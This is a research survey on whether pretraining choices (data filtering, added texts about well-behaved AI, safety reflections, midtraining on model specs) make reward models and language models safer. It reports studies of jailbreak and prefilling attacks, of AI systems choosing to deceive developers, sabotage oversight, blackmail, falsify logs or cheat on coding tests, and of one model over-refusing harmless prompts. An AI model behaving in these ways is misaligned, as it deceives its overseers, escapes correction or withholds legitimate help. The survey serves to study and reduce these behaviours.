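There is plenty of evidence that the starting model affects a reward model's accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found large differences when only the base model changed. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on post-trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model all scored higher than one built on the base model. Neither result shows how a policy's true quality changes as optimisation continues. The POLAR experiments did find better policies at similar reward-model accuracy, but a final score for each policy doesn't show when during optimisation its true reward peaked.

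To test whether pretraining helps a learned reward withstand optimisation, researchers could pretrain networks of the same size and design on different amounts and kinds of text, with several seeds for each. They would fine-tune all of them on comparisons labelled by a gold model and select reward models with the same accuracy on ordinary pairs, say 72%. Models with weaker pretraining may need more labels to reach that accuracy, so a second comparison should keep the number of labels equal and let accuracy vary. The gold model should be pretrained differently from the reward models, because Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that it would otherwise share some of their errors and miss part of the overoptimisation. People should also judge a sample of answers from before and after the gold model's score peaks during optimisation against each reward model.

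Each reward model would then be tested with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, using the same reference policy. Both methods are needed because perfect accuracy isn't enough for reinforcement learning but, as Razin and colleagues also proved, is enough for best-of-n sampling. Repeating the runs with a second reference policy would show how much of any benefit comes from the restraint imposed by the reference policy rather than from the reward model.

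If pretraining removes exploitable errors, b should be lower for the better-pretrained reward models even at equal accuracy. With a = 1, even a modest drop in b from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the best-of-n peak from about 147 samples to about 1,400 and raises the peak gain in true reward from 1 to 1.25. If the curves coincide instead, pretraining protects against overoptimisation only by making the reward model more accurate. Developers could then get the same protection from any other method that raises accuracy equally.

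## Whether safer pretraining data makes a safer system

Pretraining also shapes how a language model behaves before it receives any human feedback. Several research groups have tried to improve that behaviour by changing the pretraining text, hoping to make the finished system safer. Kaufmann and colleagues made a different claim about safety, which concerned accidents while a machine is learning.

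A safe system in this sense refuses harmful requests and doesn't pursue harmful ends of its own. These need separate tests because a model could pass either one and fail the other. For example, it might refuse every request for malware and still hide its own mistakes from the people overseeing it. To test refusals, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model goes along with. Many of these requests are jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get around a refusal. To test for harmful ends, researchers put the model in a situation where it could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, and record what it does.

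### What a better starting point would change

A base model learns to continue many kinds of text, including stories and articles about AI. Post-training then uses far less data to make some of the resulting behaviours more common and others rarer. If the base model behaves better, post-training has less to correct, and any bad behaviour that remains does less harm.

Under the KL-regularised objective, the choice of base model should matter more when the reward model doesn't separate good actions from bad ones. Suppose a model has to choose between a good action and a bad one. The optimal policy multiplies the base model's odds of choosing the bad action by exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is how much higher the reward model scores the good action and β is the weight on the KL penalty. Take β = 0.1 and two base models, one that chooses the bad action 45% of the time and another that does so 9% of the time.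 If Δ is 0.5, the rates fall to about 0.5% and 0.07%. If Δ is zero because nobody labelled anything similar, the rates stay at 45% and 9%.

Better pretraining should therefore help most in situations that the preference labels don't cover. (The reward model may have inherited values from its own base model, so its scores there needn't be neutral.)

Self-supervised learning would deserve only part of the credit for any gain in safety. Somebody has to decide which text is safe, and in most of the recent experiments, language models already trained to behave well wrote the added text. Some human feedback therefore reaches the new model indirectly, through that text.

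### Feedback during pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, brought preferences into pretraining itself. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens. There were three tasks: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows a style guide. Automatic tools scored every sentence or line of the training text, so human judgment entered only indirectly. The researchers compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using the scores:

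- **Filtering** removes documents with a low average score.
- **Conditional training** puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence or line. The model learns from both, and users later ask it to continue from the "good" marker.
- **Unlikelihood training** makes the model less likely to produce the low-scoring passages.
- **Reward-weighted regression** gives high-scoring passages more weight in training.
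- **Advantage-weighted regression** does the same, but with scores measured against what the model expected at that point.

Conditional training offered the best balance between clean output and general ability. It cut the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well against unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it damaged general ability more than any other method. The two regression methods achieved little.

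The researchers then tested whether feedback could be introduced later in pretraining. They took ordinary models that had finished half or nine tenths of pretraining and used the scores only for the remainder. Conditional training from the start reached a personal information score of 0.0013, where lower is better. Using feedback for the last half reached 0.0018 at best, and for the last tenth 0.0023. When another language model searched for prompts that would make the models leak personal information, the model trained with feedback throughout took ten rounds of attack to do as badly as a fine-tuned model did after one, and it was still getting worse after the tenth.

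These results favour early feedback, but the models that received feedback earlier also received more of it. Isolating the effect of timing would require giving each model the same number of scored tokens. The comparison also leaves out RLHF, because Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and found that it could not compete with supervised fine-tuning. The tasks concern unwanted content in text, so they do not test whether a model would refuse a request or deceive someone.

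### Rewriting harmful text

Two years later, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) described a way to teach a model about harm during pretraining. The researchers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote passages with scores of 1 to 3, adding context and explaining why the content was sensitive. It turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then turned those dialogues into educational articles. The researchers also scattered a warning marker through unsafe text. As the model writes, their search method, SafeBeam, repeatedly discards the half of the possible continuations that the marker is most likely to follow.

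The resulting model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters. Before any post-training, attacks on SafeLM succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a model with standard pretraining. After ordinary safety training, both rates were close to zero. When the researchers then fine-tuned both models on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time on SafeLM and 38.8% on the standard model.

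Ordinary post-training could correct the standard model's refusal behaviour, at least on these tests, but safer pretraining made that correction harder to lose.

The researchers also built up the pretraining data in stages and repeated the test after mathematics training each time.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
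| Plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |

Adding the warning markers brought the rate down to about 8%. Introducing the markers only during fine-tuning left it at about 30%.

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly easier to attack. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful content doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but a five-point difference with only one training run per model is weak evidence for it.

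### Text about well-behaved AI

The SafeLM experiments tested refusals, while Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a model's own choices. They suspected that a language model learns how an AI is supposed to behave from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive or rebel. If so, training on this writing could help cause the behaviour it describes.

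The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion for midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected data.

- The baseline used ordinary text.
- A filtered version left out text that matched a list of terms about AI, which removed 9.3% of the main pretraining data.
- A third version had about 1% of added text on AI systems that behave badly.
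- A fourth had about 1% of added text on AI systems that face a high-stakes decision and choose well.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it appear faithful while being loyal to the model's current goals. The researchers generated the added text from 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents for and against each. They held out the other 1,503, which were based on textbook chapters, to see whether the effect would carry over to them.

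After pretraining, all four versions went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned option. The last two columns show results from tests that included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, main questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
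|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Good AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Adding a small amount of text about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while filtering cut them only to 31%. Post-training narrowed the gap, but the baseline still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the best version. The effect was almost as large on the held-out questions, so the model hadn't simply memorised the right answer to each scenario.

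However, the baseline may have had only a weak tendency either way. Its 45% is close to the 50% that random choice would score, and it was also the version most inclined to favour an option because of its position in the list. The added text may therefore have given the model a disposition it mostly lacked, which is useful but different from correcting a bad one.

The added text also closely resembled the test. It described AI systems in the same kinds of situation, and the held-out questions came from similar literature and had the same two-option format. Adding fiction about kind and steadfast AI companions, instead of text about the specific decisions, helped much less. The researchers suggest this could be because much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, or because a model of this size can't apply examples of gentle behavior to high-stakes decisions.

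OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size trained without this added text, chose the misaligned option 7.7% of the time under the same instruction, slightly less often than the best version here. The comparison isn't controlled, because OLMo 2 7B is much more capable and had different data and post-training, but it suggests that developers can reach similar rates on this test by other means.

The added text seems to have made the models somewhat less capable. The baseline averaged 49% on seven standard tests after post-training, compared with 45% for the version with good AI text throughout and 47% for two versions that received it late. Accuracy fell from 66% to 55% on one test of everyday physical reasoning, while the ability to follow instructions stayed the same. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so they couldn't tell how much of this was chance variation between runs.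 Their error bars only reflect different wordings of the questions.

### The model that learned from bad examples

The version with added text about badly behaved AI made the most misaligned choices before post-training. After post-training, it unexpectedly made fewer (20.9% in the table) than either the baseline or the filtered version.

Tice and colleagues point to a possible explanation in earlier work on offensive language. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model has to represent something well before anyone can reliably remove it. A language model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. The researchers measure the entanglement of concept i as

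E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless concept, moving the model's internal state one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless one. At 0.3, the same correction does much less damage. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve concepts, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

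They then trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the total. Simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly better from the internal features of the model with the most 4chan text, raising average accuracy by about one percentage point. The models produced more toxic text as the share of 4chan rose. But when the researchers shifted the models' internal features away from toxicity as they generated text, some of the models trained on 4chan became less toxic than the one trained without it, although too much 4chan text cancelled this benefit.

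This could explain why the version with bad AI text was easier to correct. But post-training differs from shifting a model's features directly, and most of the safety examples used here were about dangerous requests and toxic language, not deception or power-seeking. Also, when Tice and colleagues added the same kind of bad text only in midtraining or just after it, the final rates were 42% and 43%, well above the baseline's 34%. If bad examples gave post-training a clearer target, late ones should have helped too. Perhaps the model needs a long time to learn the distinction. With a single run of each version, the 20.9% could also be due to chance.

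### Removing text or adding it

The case for filtering looks weak if a developer can add good text instead. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, when the model was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, combining filtering with added text gave 7.3% misaligned choices after post-training, against 9.3% with added text alone. Without that instruction, the combination did slightly worse, at 15.6% against 13.2%. Filtering alone did help, which seems to conflict with the result for SafeLM.

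Tice and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI, which left their model with little basis for predicting how an AI behaves. The SafeLM experiment kept only the safest text on any subject, then tested whether the model could recognise harmful requests. Removing stories about scheming machines may be harmless, but a model trained on little text about fraud or violence may be worse at recognising requests for help with them.

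Filtering also can't remove what a model can work out for itself. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, June 2026) demonstrated this with text about invented drugs and their effects. Some text went from a drug to its effect, for example that drug B causes heart failure, and other text went from an effect to a drug that causes it. The researchers counted it as harmful only to tell someone which drug would cause a given dangerous effect, since a poisoner would look for that information, while a doctor needs to know the dangers of a given drug.

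They trained small models on different versions of this text, taught all of them to refuse harmful questions, and then attacked them. One attack was prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. The other began by fine-tuning the model on harmless examples.

| Treatment of harmful text | Prefilling attack | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Remove harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
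| Rewrite them as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove harmful statements and add safety verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The first model had never seen a harmful statement, but it had learned both the forward facts and how to reverse a fact from the safe examples. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both attack rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. These percentages don't transfer to real medicine, which is far more complex than the experiment's world. The same problem probably exists there, though, because much dangerous knowledge is ordinary knowledge used for a different purpose.

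### Reflections inside the text

The safety verdicts in the last row of that table come from Safety Reflection Pretraining. It divides every training document into passages of about 100 words, and a small classifier adds a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each one. The text stops after an unsafe passage. The model learns to write the verdicts itself, so during use it can check its own answer every few sentences and stop if the verdict is "unsafe". Post-training examples follow the same pattern.

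In a test with real web text and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method resisted prefilled answers and optimised jailbreaks better than SafeLM did. To see what pretraining contributed, Li, Tang and colleagues also trained a model that learned to write verdicts only in post-training. That model caught 80% of unsafe answers. The model that practised writing verdicts throughout pretraining caught 91%, but it raised slightly more false alarms, with a precision of 95% compared with 98%.

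This is good evidence that pretraining can make a model better at recognising harmful content, since the comparison model was trained on the same verdicts at the end of training. But the protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Attackers who fine-tuned the model on harmful examples succeeded 7% of the time when the developer could mix in a few safety examples and prompt the model to begin with a verdict. Without those two measures, they succeeded 79.5% of the time. The method also works much like a built-in content filter, and the researchers did not test whether it affects what a model does in pursuit of its own goals.

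In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used reflections to teach values instead of verdicts. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an AI assistant. They then had a language model write reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents, in the first person, as an assistant that holds those principles. Half the chosen text was harmful and half harmless. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. In post-training, the assistant answered in the same voice.

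The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, those with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than a model without comments. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest.

Post-training could hide these gains. When the researchers post-trained the models on ordinary answers to the same questions, the improvement on the dilemmas did not appear. They describe the missing step as persona binding, in which post-training connects the assistant to the character that the model learned in pretraining. Good dispositions may leave less to correct, as the original argument holds, but the finished system won't necessarily use them.

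Another experiment shows that some of what a model learns in pretraining persists after post-training when both use the same voice. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model pretrained with comments still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model pretrained without comments never cited them. Wording also mattered, since in smaller models third-person comments and plain summaries were hardly better than no comments on a test of following the constitution.

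Minder and colleagues also tested SafeLM and found that it refused 33% of harmless prompts, compared with 14% to 17% for their own smaller models. SafeLM's developers had not seen this problem on their own set of harmless requests. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17%, but attacks succeeded more often. Some of SafeLM's resistance to attack had apparently come from refusing too much.

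### Early or late

If safer text works as well when added at the end of pretraining, developers can train an existing model on it, but if it has to be included from the start, they must train a new model every time they change the text.

Tice and colleagues found that adding text about well-behaved AI late in training gave most of the benefit. The table shows misaligned choices on the main questions when this text was added at different times. "After midtraining" refers to a final billion tokens of training, half of them about well-behaved AI.

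| Good AI text added | Base model | Post-trained, no added instruction | Post-trained, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| In midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| After midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Text added late in pretraining had the strongest effect on the base model, but post-training undid more of that effect. Even so, after post-training, the model that received the text at the very end did almost as well as the one that received it throughout, with less than a tenth as much of the text.

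Minder and colleagues reached a different conclusion about values. When they concentrated the same comments in midtraining, the model chose the risky option in dilemmas about as often as the model trained without comments. The version with comments from the start did 19 points better than the midtraining version. In smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, the gap was only about 4 points. The researchers take this as a sign that early training matters more as models grow, but two sizes with one run each are not enough to establish a trend.

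The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two tests required different things. The text from Tice and colleagues showed AI systems making the kinds of decisions that their test covered, and a model can learn a specific answer late in training. Minder and colleagues added comments to ordinary web pages and tested dilemmas that none of the comments discussed, so their model had to apply general principles to new cases. A model may need more time, or more varied examples, to learn general principles.

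In the same experiments, comments added during midtraining protected against jailbreaks at least as well as comments included from the start, so late training was enough for refusals.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that the best time to introduce safety measures depends on how the finished model generates text. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models came from training on safe text first and introducing the measures after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With SafeBeam, introducing them from the start worked best. A single rule for all safety training therefore seems unlikely. Using safe text alone throughout pretraining was the worst option, which agrees with the SafeLM result.

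### The same models after RLHF

These experiments don't show how the different versions would behave after RLHF. Tice and colleagues used DPO, which is similar but doesn't train the policy on its own new answers, scored by a learned reward. Minder and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and they say it is an open problem whether the effects survive reinforcement learning. Both also judged models by which of a few listed options they favoured. A model can pick the honest option from a list and still act dishonestly during a long task in which nobody points out the choice.

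A better test would put all four versions from Tice and colleagues through RLHF with the same reward model, using several training runs per version. At their estimate of about $35,000 per run, five runs of each would cost around $700,000. Their model could not carry out long tasks, and one that could would cost more.

The researchers should collect two sets of preference labels, one covering ordinary requests, including harmful ones, and another that adds situations where an AI could escape oversight or mislead the people in charge. They should test each set at several sizes, from a few hundred comparisons to tens of thousands. A second round could build each reward model on the same pretrained version as its policy, because developers would often do this and the two might then share faults.

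The models would then work on multi-step tasks with simulated tools. For example, a model might have to free up space on a server where the quickest way is to delete the records of its own actions. A separate test would use harmful requests, with harmless ones mixed in to catch needless refusals.

If better pretraining leaves less to correct, the version with good AI text should need fewer comparisons to reach a given rate of bad behaviour. If the labels cover only ordinary requests, all four versions should learn to refuse about equally well but still differ in whether they delete the records. Adding labels that cover oversight should narrow that difference. If the versions differ on two-option questions but behave alike on the server, the added text has only taught the model which answer to pick.

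## Whether the effects of pretraining last through later training

An effect of pretraining persists if two models that differed before post-training still differ after reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning. To measure this, researchers need models with different pretraining but the same later training. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, for example, pretraining on text about well-behaved AI created a difference between two base models on the main questions, and about 60% of that difference remained after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

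A difference between two pretrained models can disappear because later training undoes what one model learned, or because it teaches the other model the same thing. In the second case neither model has got worse, but the developer could have skipped the special pretraining.

The effects of pretraining that last through later training can be good or bad. The reward models biased towards "Freedom" or "Love" kept that bias through training on tens of thousands of comparisons, although nobody had chosen it. If a base model has learned to hide its mistakes, its developer will want later training to remove that habit as quickly as possible.

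### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. They start from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. A word to which the model gives probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a word with probability 1/8 takes three, so a model that predicts a dataset well can also store it in few bits. A network of limited size has to divide its capacity among all its training data, and it saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset well.

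Suppose a model has trained on a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a much smaller alignment dataset D₂, and then trains on a little new data. Under the assumptions of Ji and colleagues, its fit to each old dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

Here Δ is the change in the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the dataset's. If the pretraining text D₁ is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data D₂, new data that raises the divergence from D₁ by 0.0001 raises the divergence from D₂ by 1. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

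The theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, whereas real training uses them one after another and usually leaves the pretraining text out of the later stages. It also implies that only the amount of text matters, so a document would have the same effect at the start of pretraining as at the end. But Minder and colleagues found that comments included from the start changed a model's values more than the same comments in midtraining. Tice and colleagues nevertheless cite elasticity as a reason to shape a model's behaviour during pretraining.

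In one of two tests, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a model on three equal parts of a dataset and saved a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers, which moved them back towards the base model, gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons across three Llama models and three datasets. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different answers, so the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

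In their second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews started out the most positive, but they became negative fastest and ended up less positive than the others. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models getting close to their pretraining distribution. They found the same pattern when they trained models to give safe answers and then unsafe ones.

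This rebound grew with model size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also grew with the amount of pretraining data across TinyLlama checkpoints saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If the effect is real, it should make alignment harder to maintain as models grow.

But larger models generally learn faster from any examples, so the quick drop may only show how fast they learned from the negative reviews. Fine-tuning on neutral text would be a better test, because a model that returned to its original mix of positive and negative reviews without seeing any negative ones would show a real pull towards pretraining. All these experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, and Ji and colleagues say the cost prevented them from checking for elasticity throughout a model's training.

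### The same documents in a reasoning model

Tice and colleagues stopped at DPO, but OpenAI researchers continued into reinforcement learning in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). They made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained the first on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents (about 340 million tokens) about AI systems that choose well, and the second on the same number of documents about AI systems that choose badly. The third skipped this step.

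All three versions then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or strengthen the effect of the documents. The three finished models were about equally capable.

On Tice and colleagues' own two-option questions, the model trained on documents about good AI did best and the one trained on documents about bad AI did worst, as expected. All three models chose the aligned option more often than in the original experiments, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the questions drawn from a textbook, which were less like the documents.

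The researchers also ran seven tests in a chat format, covering behaviour such as deceiving users, sabotaging oversight and blackmail. The model trained on documents about good AI and the model trained on documents about bad AI had similar results on five of the tests. The first did better on blackmail, and the second did better on a benchmark of difficult moral trade-offs. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents.

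In the last group of tests, the models acted as agents. Some tasks gave them a chance to break rules secretly, and others were coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. The model trained on good examples did best on two of the scheming tests, those on collusion and falsified logs, and worst on one about checking long documents.

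OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the model more familiar with AI misbehaviour, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. This would also fit Tice and colleagues' surprising result that a model pretrained on stories of bad AI made fewer misaligned choices after post-training. If OpenAI is right, the lasting effect of pretraining is familiarity with the subject rather than a disposition to behave well.

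The OpenAI researchers describe these as early negative results and remain hopeful about other versions of the method. They tested one type of document, at one point in training, with one run for each version. They suggest that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the effects would have lasted longer if the documents had been introduced earlier. Leaving out safety training made the comparison cleaner but may have made the documents less effective. Minder and colleagues found that good dispositions from pretraining can stay hidden unless post-training connects them to the assistant, and training on mathematics and coding problems does little to make that connection.

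### Explaining the values first

Chloe Li and colleagues introduced Model Spec Midtraining in May 2026. A model spec is a written description of how a model should behave. Before alignment fine-tuning, they train the model on text that discusses the spec and the values behind it. This text is meant to explain the examples used later in fine-tuning.

In one experiment, one model was first trained on documents that linked a taste for cream cheese to affordability, and another on documents that linked it to being pro-American. Fine-tuning then taught both models to favour cream cheese. If the method works, the same examples about cheese should make the first model favour affordable things in general and the second favour American ones.

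Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the models learned from the cheese examples, as opposed to making the models more pro-American directly. For each value they calculated

both − fine-tuning only − documents only + neither

where each term is how strongly a model with that training favours the value. Suppose the four scores are 70, 40, 50 and 40. The documents raise the score by 10 points on their own and by 30 points when fine-tuning follows, so the result is 20. In the actual experiment, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five could not be told apart from zero. The strongest effect for affordability came from Mistral Nemo, which showed no clear effect for America. With one training run for each combination, it is hard to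 know how much of this unevenness is chance.

The evidence was stronger on a test of whether a model acting as an agent takes harmful actions, which Baines and colleagues ran on the models that Chloe Li's group had released. An ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters took harmful actions 67% of the time. Alignment fine-tuning reduced this to 48%, and adding the documents before fine-tuning reduced it to 3%. On the newer Qwen3, fine-tuning alone reduced the rate from 51% to 14%, and adding the documents lowered it only to 11%.

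Li's group had also reported that the method makes a model less sensitive to fine-tuning examples that contradict the spec. Baines and colleagues recreated this experiment, for which the original training code and contradictory examples were not public. With Qwen2.5, they found the following rates of harmful behaviour:

| Fine-tuning examples that contradict the spec | Fine-tuning only | Documents first |
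|---|---:|---:|
| None | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |

When 20% of the examples contradicted the spec, the model that had read the documents returned to 67%, the same rate as the ordinary model. Qwen3 returned to its own starting rate only when 80% of the examples contradicted the spec.

The original paper showed a flatter curve. But it gave a harmful rate of about 50% for the Qwen2.5 model with no contradictory examples, while another figure in the paper gave 5%. A curve that starts near its maximum can't rise much, so the high starting value may explain the apparent resistance.

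With 2% contradictory examples, the gap between the two models shrank only slightly, from 38 points to 34. By the definition used here, which compares the two models, most of the effect of midtraining persisted at this dose. But the midtrained model became five times as likely to do harm as it was without those examples, which is alarming for anyone who meant to rely on it.

### How 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens

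Most of Baines and colleagues' evidence comes from Dispatch, a simpler setting they created, in which an AI clerk in an invented world assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk could either follow a charter, which assigns work by rules about skill, specialty and who has had the fewest voyages, or always choose the cheapest crew. The researchers wrote one set of documents in which clerks follow the charter and another in which they maximise profit.

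The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters. It was first trained on four passes through 47.5 million tokens of one set, mixed with ordinary text, and then went through general instruction training. Finally, it was trained on 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice of crew, so either could explain the examples. The test used cases in which the two motives led to different choices.

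The table shows how often each model followed the motive from its documents, first after training on those ambiguous examples and then after the researchers replaced 164 of them with examples that favoured the other motive.

| Motive in the documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the other motive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

Midtraining determined how the model interpreted ambiguous examples, but a few clear examples outweighed it. A developer who only asked the charter model about its values would have missed this problem, because its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit.

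This result is less surprising than the ratio of tokens suggests. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so all the evidence from fine-tuning about which motive to follow came from the 164, and all of them favored the same one. Someone who had read a company's charter but then saw the company choose profit every time profit conflicted with the charter would also conclude that the charter didn't matter much.

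If the 2% are labelling mistakes, the developer doesn't want the model to learn from them. Such mistakes would usually point in both directions. Baines and colleagues tested something close to this by making 10% of the examples favour each motive, and both the charter and profit effects still weakened.

The profit motive survived better than the charter, possibly because the model already leaned somewhat towards the cheaper option from its original pretraining. The researchers tried to build a world without such associations, but they acknowledge that the model probably had a profit motive beforehand. If so, the difference is slight evidence for elasticity, since the behaviour closer to ordinary text was harder to remove.

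Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated, by including two of the charter's seven clauses in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Training on the documents raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed these two clauses from 19% to 53%, but a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing a clerk applying them. This is a weakness for safety, because developers most need good behaviour in situations they can't demonstrate.

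In a second setting, models were midtrained on text about a fictional "Python 4" with eight unusual rules, then fine-tuned on code that used four of them. The fine-tuning examples only left out the other four rules, but the largest model's use of those rules still fell from about 75% to 50%, so knowledge from midtraining can fade even without training against it.

Replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Training may have favoured picking the lowest price because it is simpler than applying the charter and earns the same reward when it gives the right answer. In the version with written reasoning, the model often reasoned about the charter's rules,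 sometimes quoting them word for word, but then chose the cheaper crew.

The researchers acknowledge that Dispatch is a simple setting without the complexity of real safety problems, and that most results come from a single training run. Their instruction training was about a tenth the size of a full pipeline and included no RLHF. They also expect that the leading AI companies have better midtraining methods than the public ones the study copied. They conclude that midtraining helps when later training is consistent with it and covers the desired behaviour, but that it can't make up for faults in later training.

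According to Baines and colleagues' review of earlier work, however, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) found that documents about a constitution improved behaviour on agent tasks outside the training data, and that the improvement could last through later reinforcement learning. The two findings are compatible because that reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it would not be expected to undo the documents' effect. It was therefore an easier test than reinforcement learning that rewards the opposite behaviour.

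### When the reward favours bad behaviour

In RLHF, a reward can favour bad behaviour because people sometimes approve of answers that harm them. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, simulated this with 11 instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A language model played the users and rated each answer by how satisfied the user would be. Half the users responded best to sensible advice, while the other half wanted approval for something harmful, such as taking up smoking to lose weight. The model being trained could recognise this second group from clues in the prompt.

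The researchers measured how much more harmful each model's answers to the second group became, then ranked the models by this increase and by size. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that the increase was always greater in larger models, and −1 that it was always smaller.

| Setting | Correlation between size and harm |
|---|---:|
| Life coach for users with ongoing problems | −0.84 |
| General chatbot asked for advice | +0.81 |
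| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as life coaches and more harmful in the other two settings. Controlled changes to the settings showed that the reversal came from features such as the role given to the model and whether it had to infer a user's weakness from their writing style. Larger models are probably better at inferring this. In the life coach setting, the user's weakness was stated outright, and the larger models found safe answers that users rated just as highly.

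Most existing safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would behave badly. Scores for resisting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) predicted it in the general advice setting, but not reliably in the others. Testing a base model or a newly post-trained one may therefore be a poor way to predict how well its good behaviour will last through training on a bad reward.

Eshuijs and colleagues also found that a model has some protection when it learns only from its own answers, because reinforcement learning can't reward a harmful answer that the model never gives. This is the reverse of the exploration problem, in which good answers are too rare to learn from. Each run in these experiments sampled about 3,000 answers. A model that gave a harmful answer 1% of the time would produce around 30 that training could reinforce. If better pretraining cut the rate to one in 100,000,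 the model would have about a 3% chance of producing at least one.

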